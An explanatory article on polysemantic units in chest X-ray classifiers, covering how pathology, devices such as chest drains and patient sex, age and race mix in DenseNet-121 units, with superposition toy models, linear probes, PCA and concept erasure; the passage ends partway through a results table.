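# Polysemantic units in chest X-ray classifiers: how pathology, anatomy and patient characteristics mix in one unit, and how the mixing is detected

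## What a unit in a chest X-ray classifier is, and when it counts as polysemantic

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list: pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), effusion (fluid in the same space), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and so on. The network computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers, and a unit is one channel of such a layer. Researchers studying how a classifier works often begin by asking what in the image makes a given unit active. Some units are active for a single thing, but a unit can also be active for both a disease sign and something else, such as a pacemaker, a collarbone or the patient's sex. Such a unit is usually called polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". The mixing is a practical problem because later layers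 receive one number from the unit, and that number can be the same whether fluid or a pacemaker produced it.

### One radiograph through a DenseNet-121

Huang, Liu and colleagues designed DenseNet-121 for everyday photographs (*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, 2016). Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues took a copy already trained on photographs and trained it further on chest X-rays, first with one output for pneumonia and then with 14 outputs (*CheXNet*, 2017). Their model made DenseNet-121 the popular choice for classifying chest X-rays, according to *An Aggregate Method for Thorax Diseases Classification* (2020).

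The radiograph enters at 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 kernels, small grids of weights that slide across the image. At every position, the network multiplies a kernel's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, and the grid of results is a feature map. The first layer produces 64 maps, each 112 × 112, and a pooling step shrinks them to 56 × 56. Four "dense blocks" follow. Each layer in a block takes as input all the maps that came before it in that block and adds 32 new ones. Between blocks, a transition layer halves the number of maps and their side length. The first block has 6 layers and raises the count from 64 maps to 256, which is then halved to 128. The second has 12 layers and raises it to 512, halved to 256. The third has 24 layers and raises it to 1,024, halved to 512. The last has 16 layers and ends with 1,024 maps, each 7 × 7.

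Each of the 1,024 maps is a unit. The network then averages each map over its 49 positions, which leaves one number per unit, *z<sub>k</sub>* for unit *k*. The list of 1,024 numbers is the embedding. For each finding *c* the last layer computes

$$p_c = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\, z_k\Big)$$

where *w<sub>c,k</sub>* is the weight from unit *k* to finding *c*, *b<sub>c</sub>* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each finding has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not add up to one and a single film can score high for several findings.

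Every unit has a weight to every finding, 14,336 weights in all, and the design doesn't reserve any unit for one disease. Averaging each unit's map also discards position, so a strong response in one corner and a faint response across the whole film can produce the same number in the embedding. This is one reason a study of a unit's map and a study of its embedding coordinate may describe the same unit differently.

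Rajpurkar and colleagues also applied the weights to the maps before averaging, to draw a heatmap for each finding: *M<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>c,k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>*, where *f<sub>k</sub>* is the map of unit *k*. The heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but because it adds up all 1,024 units, it cannot show which of them supplied the evidence or what they responded to. One published example is a film with both a pneumothorax and a chest tube, and in the caption they attribute the evidence to the abnormal lung. A 7 × 7 map stretched over the film is a poor way to tell a tube from trapped air when the two lie close together.

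A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Attention heads, components that run side by side within a layer, then pass information between patches, and the network produces an embedding of the whole image. The later layers have no kernels to examine, so researchers examine coordinates of the embedding or whole attention heads. The output stage can also differ. CheXzero and BioViL-T, two of the ten models compared in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), score a finding by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of a written prompt. The prompt's embedding takes the place of the fixed weights *w<sub>c,k</sub>* in CheXNet.

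### The datasets, and where their labels come from

This literature repeatedly uses three public collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built the first, *ChestX-ray8*, and soon enlarged it from eight diseases to fourteen and renamed it ChestX-ray14. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released the second, *CheXpert*. The third is MIMIC-CXR, and Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) described its most widely used form in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. The patient count for MIMIC-CXR comes from *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025), which also mentions later label sets for the same images with 26 and then 40 categories.

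| Dataset | Images | Patients | Source | Labels | Label for devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | NIH Clinical Center, 1992–2015 | 14 diseases | None |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 12 pathologies, "Support Devices", "No Finding" | Positive in 56.4% of training studies |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 65,379 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2011–2016 | Same 14 as CheXpert | Positive in 28.8% of studies |

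Software produced most of these labels from the radiologists' written reports, without using the images. The programs search a report for the names of findings, then apply rules to separate mentions like "no pneumothorax" from positive findings. On 900 reports that annotators had read by hand, Wang and colleagues measured precision and recall of about 94%. Those figures measure agreement with the report, which can leave findings out. In MIMIC-CXR, the software found atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) in 19.8% of studies and an explicit statement that it was absent in 0.4%. Roughly three quarters of the studies have no atelectasis label, so anyone who wants films without atelectasis has to treat a missing label as a negative one.

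One image can carry several disease labels. In ChestX-ray14, 9,348 of the 13,307 images labeled with effusion (70%) also have at least one other disease label. For pneumonia, the share is 77%.

The "Support Devices" label lumps pacemakers, catheters and tubes together, and none of the three collections came with labels for chest drains, the tubes that let air or fluid out of the chest. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no background in medical imaging went through CheXpert films until they had 300 with both a pneumothorax and a drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain classifier on drain labels for a subset of CheXpert, then kept only its most confident predictions for the rest of the dataset. The classifier scored 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some traces of how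 a film was made have no label. In MIMIC-CXR, the process that stripped patients' names and dates from the pixels left in other text, including "MICU", which marks a film from the medical intensive care unit and which a classifier could use as a hint that the patient is very ill.

### Polysemantic, confounded and conjunctive units

Suppose a unit is active when fluid blunts the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, and is also active over the metal case of a pacemaker on a film with clear lungs. Either one is enough by itself. That is a polysemantic unit. To see what it does to a prediction, take some invented numbers: the pacemaker raises the unit's average by 0.8, and the unit's weight to effusion is 1.5. The pacemaker then adds 1.2 to the sum inside the sigmoid, and a film that stood at a 10% probability of effusion moves to 27%, unless other units pull it back. (Why a network would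 build such a unit is a separate matter; the leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units.)

A confounded unit can be mistaken for a polysemantic one. Suppose a unit responds only to chest drains, the common treatment for pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found drains on 80% of the pneumothorax films in their ChestX-ray14 test set. This unit would be active on those films without responding to trapped air.

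A conjunctive unit is active only when both concepts are present. For example, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) with fluid in the lungs (edema) is a common presentation of heart failure, and a unit might respond to the combination but not to either finding alone. Such a unit would roughly be a heart failure unit, not a mixture of cardiomegaly and edema.

The stock example of a polysemantic unit in natural-image models is one that responds to both cats and cars. Such a unit is easy to recognize as mixed because many photographs show one without the other. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar case, a unit that responds strongly to donuts and to carrots. Methods for natural images rely on the concepts appearing in separate images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines a unit as polysemantic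 if the images that activate it fall into subsets with diverging meanings. In practice, the method splits the images into two clusters and measures how much the clusters differ in direction. *PURE* (2024) splits a unit's images in two in much the same way, and found that the split produced markedly tidier groups for a few hundred of the 2,048 units in one layer.

On chest films, the same procedure can miss polysemanticity or find it where there is none. Effusion is positive in 40% of CheXpert's training studies and support devices in 56%, so the films that most strongly activate an effusion-and-device unit may well show both and form a single cluster. A unit that responds only to drains might give two clusters because some of its films came from a portable scanner and others from a fixed one. The three kinds can be told apart by how the unit responds to films that show one concept without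 the other, and a numerical test on those films comes later.

Such films can be scarce and their labels unreliable. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses newer drain labels for ChestX-ray14. Its test set has 2,665 pneumothorax films, of which 1,692 show a drain (63%, well below the earlier 80%) and 973 do not. The drain labels for films without pneumothorax came from a classifier, which marked a drain on 46% of them. That seems very high. The researchers also found missed drains on three films labelled "no drain".

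Whether a unit is polysemantic also depends on when two concepts count as distinct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, reserves "polysemantic" for units that respond to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry, and calls a unit that responds to knives, forks and spoons "faceted". The paper describes this distinction as subjective. It is hard to apply to chest findings such as effusion and edema, which are both fluid in the wrong place and can both result from heart failure in the same patient. A unit that responds to each of them without the other counts as polysemantic under the definition used here, but it is much less surprising than the unit with the pacemaker.

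Patient characteristics such as age and sex need a different test from devices. A unit's response to chest drains can be checked on films that show a drain but no pneumothorax, but no film lacks an age or a sex. The test for sex is therefore whether the unit's activity differs between men and women who have the same findings and the same devices. Devices have to be matched because they can be more common in one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that chest drains are not equally common in men and women in either ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert. A pneumothorax classifier on CheXpert performed differently for the two sexes on the natural mix of films (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. That result concerns the model's output, but a single unit could also appear to respond to sex when it is responding to drains.

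### Four claims that are easy to run together

Take a sentence like "the model encodes chest drains". It could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

It could mean that a layer contains the information, which is usually checked with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations. If a probe can tell films with drains from films without them, the information is somewhere in the layer's 1,024 activations, possibly spread so thinly that no single unit changes much. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes, trained to detect pneumothorax, to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a vision-language model, and compared the probes' confidence at each depth. Their confidence differed between the groups of films from the thirteenth block onwards, and among films without pneumothorax it was higher for those with a drain. This is evidence about layers, and it is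 indirect because the probes were not trained to detect drains.

It could mean that a particular unit responds to drains, meaning that it is more active on films that show them. All three kinds of unit can meet this criterion. A unit that detects only pneumothorax can also meet it, because drains and pneumothorax often appear together.

A stronger claim is that the unit responds to drains independently of disease. Testing it means comparing films with and without a drain, first among films that show a pneumothorax and then among films that don't. A unit that passes this test may still respond only to drains. Showing that it is polysemantic also requires evidence that it responds to pneumothorax on films with no drain.

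Finally, the sentence could mean that the prediction uses the drain. A unit can respond strongly to drains and still have a weight near zero to every finding. A prediction can also depend on drains through hundreds of units that each respond only weakly. The best-known evidence on this point comes from outputs alone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 in the manner of CheXNet and measured its AUC, the probability that a random film with the disease scores higher than a random film without it. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax films with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The natural explanation is that the model relies on the drain, though the researchers had also expected better labels on the drain films to widen the gap. Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in MedCLIP, with an AUC of 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. They compared films with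 drains only to other films with drains, so the presence of a drain could not help separate films with a pneumothorax from films without one. The two gaps therefore do not measure quite the same thing, and neither study identifies the units involved.

In *Beyond Explainability*, an introduction to interpretability for radiologists, Khosravi writes that a "neuron" in a chest X-ray model might respond to both pneumothorax and pleural effusion, or "encode both anatomical features and patient demographics". Khosravi uses these examples to explain polysemanticity and doesn't name a model, layer or measured activation. The first pair is also hard to classify under the definitions above, because air and fluid can collect in the same pleural space at the same time. A unit active on films showing both could be any of the three kinds.

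## How one unit comes to carry several concepts

Training adjusts a chest X-ray classifier's weights until its predictions fit the labels, without assigning concepts to individual units. Each unit's response is a by-product of this process, and one unit can come to respond to several concepts. The best-known explanation is superposition, which applies even to unrelated concepts. In radiology, concepts can also mix more directly, because devices, age and the patient's position often accompany a disease and so help predict its label.

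### Superposition, worked by hand

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data so that they could inspect every weight. They assume that a layer stores each feature as a direction. A feature is any property of the input, named or not. A layer of *m* units outputs *m* numbers, which fix a point in *m*-dimensional space, and a feature that is present shifts that point in a particular direction. A single unit carries the feature if the shift runs along one axis; otherwise, several units each carry part of it.

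A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In the 1,024 dimensions of DenseNet-121's embedding, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.03, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Among any 10,240 directions in that space, ten for every unit, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.03 or more, according to a bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026).

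The toy network receives a list *x* of *n* feature values, squeezes it into *m* units with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to restore the list. The squeezed version is *h* = *Wx*, where column *W<sub>i</sub>* of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*. To restore the list, the network uses the same weights in reverse, adds a constant *b* for each feature and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

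$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

For a single feature, this comes to

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by a diagonal entry of *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*. The sum is interference from every other feature that is present, each scaled by an off-diagonal entry of the same matrix. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x'*, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important.

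Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features and two units. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had units.

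Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one unit. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), with probability *p*, independently of the other. The unit adds the first feature and subtracts the second, so *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the network reads the two back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). With *p* = 5%:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Unit | Read back as | Squared error | How often |
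|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 90.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 4.75% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 4.75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0.25% |

The average error is 2*p*², or 0.005. If the unit stored only the first feature and the network always predicted "absent" for the second, the error would be *p*, or 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing gives a lower average error because it causes errors only when both features are present, whereas a dropped feature is missed every time it appears. The ReLU also helps by removing the negative leak from one feature into the other. In the larger toy networks, a slightly negative *b* also removes small positive leaks.

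The benefit of sharing a unit depends on the features being rare, and many chest X-ray labels are not. A fairer comparison is with dropping one feature and guessing its average, which gives an error of *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing has the lower error only if *p* is below one third. In CheXpert, effusion (40%) and support devices (56%) both exceed that. If the two were independent, putting them in one unit in this way would give an error of about 0.45, against 0.24 for storing the devices and guessing the average for effusion. A pacemaker and an old rib fracture would be much better candidates for sharing.

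Shi and colleagues also represent three features in two units, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart. Any one feature can be recovered perfectly when it is present alone. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer's output is the same as for an empty input. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where findings often occur together.

Two details of the toy model don't carry over to a DenseNet-121. The toy unit can go negative, but the classifier applies a ReLU before it averages each map, so a mixed unit in the embedding would have to respond positively to both concepts, rather than positively to one and negatively to the other. The final layer also takes a weighted sum of the embedding before the sigmoid, with no ReLU for each concept to remove interference. Shi and colleagues show that in the two-feature case, no linear readout explains more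 than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a concept that a later nonlinear layer could recover well.

### Mixed units in a layer with room to spare

A unit can also be mixed when the layer has enough units for each feature to have its own. Suppose a layer with two units stores two features at right angles to each other, but both are rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes. Each unit then responds to both features, yet rotating the axes to match the features recovers both exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to distinguish mixed units, which depend on how the axes are oriented, from superposition, in which the feature directions themselves overlap, so a mixed unit is not proof of superposition.

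Such a rotation is more likely in some models than in others. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which according to Elhage and colleagues encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will. In CheXzero and BioViL-T, rotating the image and text embeddings together would leave every score unchanged, so the scoring doesn't favor matching one coordinate to one concept.

Not all features gain equally from room in a layer. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat a layer's dimensions as a budget. The capacity of feature *i* is the fraction of a dimension it gets to itself:

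$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the example above, each of the two features has a capacity of ½. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer, so the best allocation gives each extra amount of capacity to the feature where it lowers the loss most.

Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a toy network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The most valuable features get a dimension each, those of intermediate value share dimensions, and the least valuable get none. The width of the middle band depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high when a quantity is nearly always close to its average and occasionally far from it. If every feature were present on 5% of films, the kurtosis would be about 18, and a feature would share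 if its value lay between roughly 12% and 100% of the threshold for a dimension of its own. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, no feature shares. The kurtosis of a feature that is either present or absent falls below 3 once it appears on more than about 21% of films. Effusion and support devices are both more common than that in CheXpert, so this model, like the two-feature case, gives no reason for them to share. The model also assumes that features are independent, which these two are not.

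In these accounts, sharing is the best use of a layer with a limited number of units. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that it can also be an accident. Before training, the weights are random, so one unit happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. Training strengthens that response. If training also penalises having many active units, the weaker responses die away and only that unit still represents the feature. Sometimes the same unit starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, and it can then end up representing both.

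With *m* units, the chance that two given features have the same leading unit is 1/*m*. In the toy network, both features stay in that unit if their weights have opposite signs, which happens half the time. Otherwise, interference pushes one of them out. With *n* features there are about *n*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared units is about *n*²/4*m*. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations with 256 features and layers of 256 to 4,096 units matched the formula closely. But the training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing never caused an error. Chest films nearly always show several things at once, so training on them would discourage some of this accidental sharing.

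### When a device or the patient's age predicts the label

Suppose that a unit feeding the pneumothorax output responds to the edge of a collapsed lung with strength *u<sub>s</sub>* and to a chest drain with strength *u<sub>t</sub>*. Let *s* and *t* be 1 on films that show the edge or the drain and 0 elsewhere. The unit's value is *z* = *u<sub>s</sub>s* + *u<sub>t</sub>t*, and the prediction is *p* = σ(*b* + *wz*). With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels (cross-entropy), each step of gradient descent changes the response to the drain in proportion to

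$$w \cdot \mathrm{mean}\big[(y-p)\,t\big]$$

where *y* is the label, 1 or 0. Early in training the model predicts roughly the same probability for every film, and the mean is then simply the covariance between the label and the drain. If films with drains are more often positive and *w* is above zero, the unit's response to drains grows. The same formula, with *s* in place of *t*, governs its response to the lung edge.

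In an invented example, 10% of films show a pneumothorax, and drains appear on 60% of those and 5% of the rest. The covariance between drain and pneumothorax is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.050. If the lung edge is visible on 80% of the positive films and something resembling it appears on 5% of the others, its covariance with pneumothorax is about 0.068. The response to the drain would at first grow almost three quarters as fast as the response to the disease. Later, as the predictions improve, *y* − *p* shrinks on the easy films, and the response to the drain keeps growing only from films where it still improves the prediction, such as those where the pneumothorax is too small to see at 224 × 224 pixels.

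The same reasoning applies to age and position. If a finding is more common in older patients, a visible sign of age, such as calcium in the wall of the aorta, has a positive covariance with the label. If the sickest patients have their films taken in bed, the visual traces of a portable film also have a positive covariance with the label.

None of this requires the drain and the lung edge to share a unit. Two units, one for each, with the same outgoing weight *w* would produce the same sum, and therefore the same prediction and loss on every film. A penalty on large weights, which is often added to training, can favour sharing. To pass both signals to the output at strength 1, two separate units need squared weights adding up to 4. One shared unit needs only about 2.8, because both signals use the same outgoing weight.

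The model's other outputs can discourage this mixing. A model trained on CheXpert's 14 labels also has to predict "Support Devices", and a collapsed lung with no device should not raise the predicted probability of a device. Training therefore favors keeping drains and trapped air distinguishable somewhere in the layer, though two mixed units with different proportions of each would be enough. ChestX-ray14 has no device label, so a unit that treats a drain as evidence of pneumothorax does not increase the model's training loss on films where both appear.

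Superposition needs more features than units and works best when the features are rare and unrelated. Correlation-driven mixing instead needs two signals that predict the same label, and it can happen in a layer with hundreds of idle units. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features tended to stay apart. The network stored them at right angles where it could, side by side where it could not, and merged them into one direction only when space ran out. Classifiers differ because their loss penalizes only wrong labels, whereas the toy network has to reconstruct every feature separately and is penalized for confusing them.

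Even under a reconstruction loss, correlated features don't always stay apart. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of text. With 200 units, words with related meanings had similar directions, and the interference was useful because "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". These clusters of related words weakened at 800 units and came back when the researchers penalised large weights. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues instead that in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, merging depends on how often two features appear together, whether or not they are correlated. Common findings can appear together often by chance alone. If effusion and devices were independent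 in CheXpert, they would still appear together in about 22% of studies.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Which concepts share a unit | A wider layer | Balancing devices across disease labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition and limited capacity | Rare concepts of middling value, often unrelated | Less sharing | Little change, unless it makes a concept much rarer or more common |
| Accident of initialisation | Arbitrary pairs, different in each training run | Less sharing, in proportion to 1/*m* | Little change |
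| Correlation with the label | Concepts that predict the same finding, similar in each run | Sharing can continue | Weaker push to respond to the device |

Rotated directions make no firm prediction about pairs, because any two concepts can be mixed by turning the axes.

The evidence for the width column comes from toy networks. One example is the accidental sharing described above. In another, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 correlated features and found that the overlap disappeared once there were 12 units. Nobody can count a chest X-ray classifier's features in advance, so it is hard to say how wide it would need to be to avoid overlap. In natural-image models, some units respond to both donuts and carrots. They fit the prediction that unrelated concepts will share a unit, but superposition, accident and rotation could each produce them.

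The drain-balancing experiment in *Slicing Through Bias* is the closest to a test of rebalancing on chest films. It measured only the model's output, and a unit could still respond to drains as strongly as before even if the gap between men and women closed. Testing the mechanism would require training the same DenseNet-121 on balanced and unbalanced films, with several random starts and layer widths. If correlation is the cause, units that respond to either drains or pneumothorax without the other present should be less common after training on balanced films, whatever the layer's width.

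## Patient and acquisition information in whole layers

Comparing single units across retrained models is slow work, and researchers have more often asked whether a whole layer carries information about the patient. Their usual tool is the linear probe. To build one for sex, a researcher runs each film through the finished model, leaves the model's weights alone and records the embedding. The probe then computes

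$$q = \sigma\Big(a + \sum_k v_k z_k\Big)$$

which has the same form as the classifier's own output for a disease. Training adjusts only the constant *a* and the weights *v<sub>k</sub>*, until *q* is high for women and low for men. The researcher then scores the probe on new patients, usually by AUC, here the chance that a random woman's film scores higher than a random man's. For race or age group, the usual figure is the average of the AUCs for each group against all the others.

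A high AUC could come from a few units or a few hundred. Suppose that *n* units each differ between men and women by *d* standard deviations, and that the rest of their variation is independent and follows a bell curve. The best probe then has an AUC of

$$\Phi\big(d\sqrt{n/2}\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One unit with a difference of 2.09 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.93. So do 436 units with a difference of 0.1 each, although any one of those alone would score 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. Real units are correlated, which changes the count, but the AUC still can't tell the two cases apart.

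The probe's weights don't show which units encode sex, either. Suppose unit 1 responds to breast tissue and pleural fluid, and unit 2 responds only to fluid. The best probe for sex subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, because that cancels the response to fluid. Unit 2 then gets a weight as large as unit 1's, even though its activity is the same in men and women.

### Sex, age and race in the embedding

Much of this work followed *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. Radiologists generally can't do this. The obvious stand-ins for race predicted it far less well, with AUCs of 0.55 for body-mass index alone, at most 0.61 for the disease labels, and 0.65 for age, sex, disease and body build combined. In most cases the networks performed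 nearly as well with only one ninth of the image. Race therefore can't be outlined on an X-ray the way a pacemaker can. Most of these networks were trained to predict race directly, so the AUCs show that X-rays contain information about race, but a disease classifier might discard it.

Probes suggest that disease classifiers retain a good deal of patient information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained separate models for "No Finding", cardiomegaly, effusion and pneumothorax, and could predict age, race and sex from each model's last layer before the output. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, fitted logistic regression, a standard linear probe, to the 1,024-number embedding of a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*,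 probed three general-purpose encoders: BiomedCLIP, trained on scientific images and their captions; DINOv2, trained on everyday photographs; and RAD-DINO, trained on radiology images.

| Model | Films | Sex | Age | Race | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.77 | Mottez and colleagues |
| BiomedCLIP | CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 | Askari and Golnari |
| DINOv2 | CheXpert | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 | Askari and Golnari |
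| RAD-DINO | CheXpert | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Askari and Golnari |
| BiomedCLIP | ChestX-ray14 | 0.94 | 0.72 | No labels | Askari and Golnari |
| RAD-DINO | ChestX-ray14 | 1.00 | 0.87 | No labels | Askari and Golnari |

The DenseNet-121 row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Mottez and colleagues split age at 70, while Askari and Golnari used four age groups and averaged the embeddings of all of each patient's films. Averaging removes noise and probably makes probing easier. RAD-DINO's training data also included CheXpert films.

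Unexpectedly, probes recover the patient's sex more accurately from DINOv2, which was trained on photographs without disease labels from chest films, than from a network trained to find disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) had already made a controlled comparison of this kind in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They fitted the same race probes to several DenseNet-121s, testing White, Asian and Black patients each against the rest. On CheXpert, the AUCs were 0.78 to 0.80 for a disease model, 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for a network with random weights. For sex, the photograph network and the disease models all scored above 0.90. So a high probe score doesn't show that disease training made any unit respond to race or sex, because the information is already in the film and even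 a network with random weights preserves some of it.

Glocker and colleagues trained a network on disease, sex and race together. It outperformed the probes on the disease model by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex, so the disease model keeps less information about race and sex than a DenseNet-121 could.

### Principal components of a disease model

A probe is trained to find the combination of units that best separates the groups, whereas principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the group labels. PCA finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction, called a mode, is a weighted mix of all 1,024 units. Because PCA doesn't choose modes to separate the groups, a mode that differs both between sick and healthy patients and between men and women comes a little closer to evidence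 of mixing than a probe's result does.

Glocker and colleagues applied PCA to the disease model's embeddings of CheXpert test films. They resampled the films to even out race, age and disease prevalence, then compared groups along each of the first four modes with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values have the same distribution. The p-values below are corrected for the number of tests.

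| Mode | "No finding" vs effusion | White vs Asian | Asian vs Black | Black vs White | Men vs women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 3 | <0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Mode 1 mostly separates disease. Mode 2 differs by disease and between Black patients and both other groups, which makes it the best candidate for a mixed direction. None of the four modes separates patients by sex, but a probe can predict it from the same embedding with an AUC above 0.90. The information about sex must therefore lie in directions along which the embeddings vary less, which a plot of the main modes would not show.

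Even mode 2 is weak evidence about units, because PCA can produce a mixed direction from unmixed units. If one unit responds to effusion and another to age, and older patients have more effusions, the two units' activations rise together and the direction of greatest variation combines both. The balancing should reduce this effect for age and disease, but Glocker and colleagues don't list devices among the things they balanced. They found no strong evidence that the model uses race, but warned that weak associations might not show in their plots. The model's effusion scores did differ between Black patients and the other two groups, so something associated with race affects the output. Their only evidence on age came from the plots, where younger patients were closer to "no finding".

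In the network trained on disease, sex and race together, sex dominated mode 1, disease was clearest in mode 2, and race appeared mainly in modes 3 and 4. Mode 2 showed no significant difference by race or sex. A layer can therefore encode all three strongly and still represent disease in a separate direction.

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis on a proprietary foundation model, a general-purpose encoder trained on more than 800,000 chest films from India and the United States. Men and women differed along all four modes. Over the first three modes, 10 of the 12 comparisons by sex or race were significant, against 4 of 12 for the CheXpert disease model. Disease detectors built on the foundation model also performed worse for some groups. Their performance on effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for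 Black patients than the average over all groups. Nobody has traced this difference in output to particular modes or units.

### Erasing age, sex and race

To find out whether a prediction uses what a probe can read, a researcher can remove the information from the embedding and retrain the final layer on what is left. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does this with a single formula. Take a yes-or-no attribute such as sex. Let δ be the average embedding for women minus the average for men, μ the average for everyone, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. The erased embedding is

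$$z' = z - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction is a linear classifier's score for how female the film looks, and the formula subtracts that fraction of the average difference. Afterwards, every unit has the same average in men and women, and no linear probe can predict sex better than chance on the films that supplied the averages. LEACE changes the embeddings less than any other linear correction that achieves this.

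Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together from their CheXpert embeddings, then tried to recover them with newly trained linear probes and with small neural networks, which can also detect nonlinear patterns.

| Encoder | Attribute | Linear probe, before → after | Neural-network probe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
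| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

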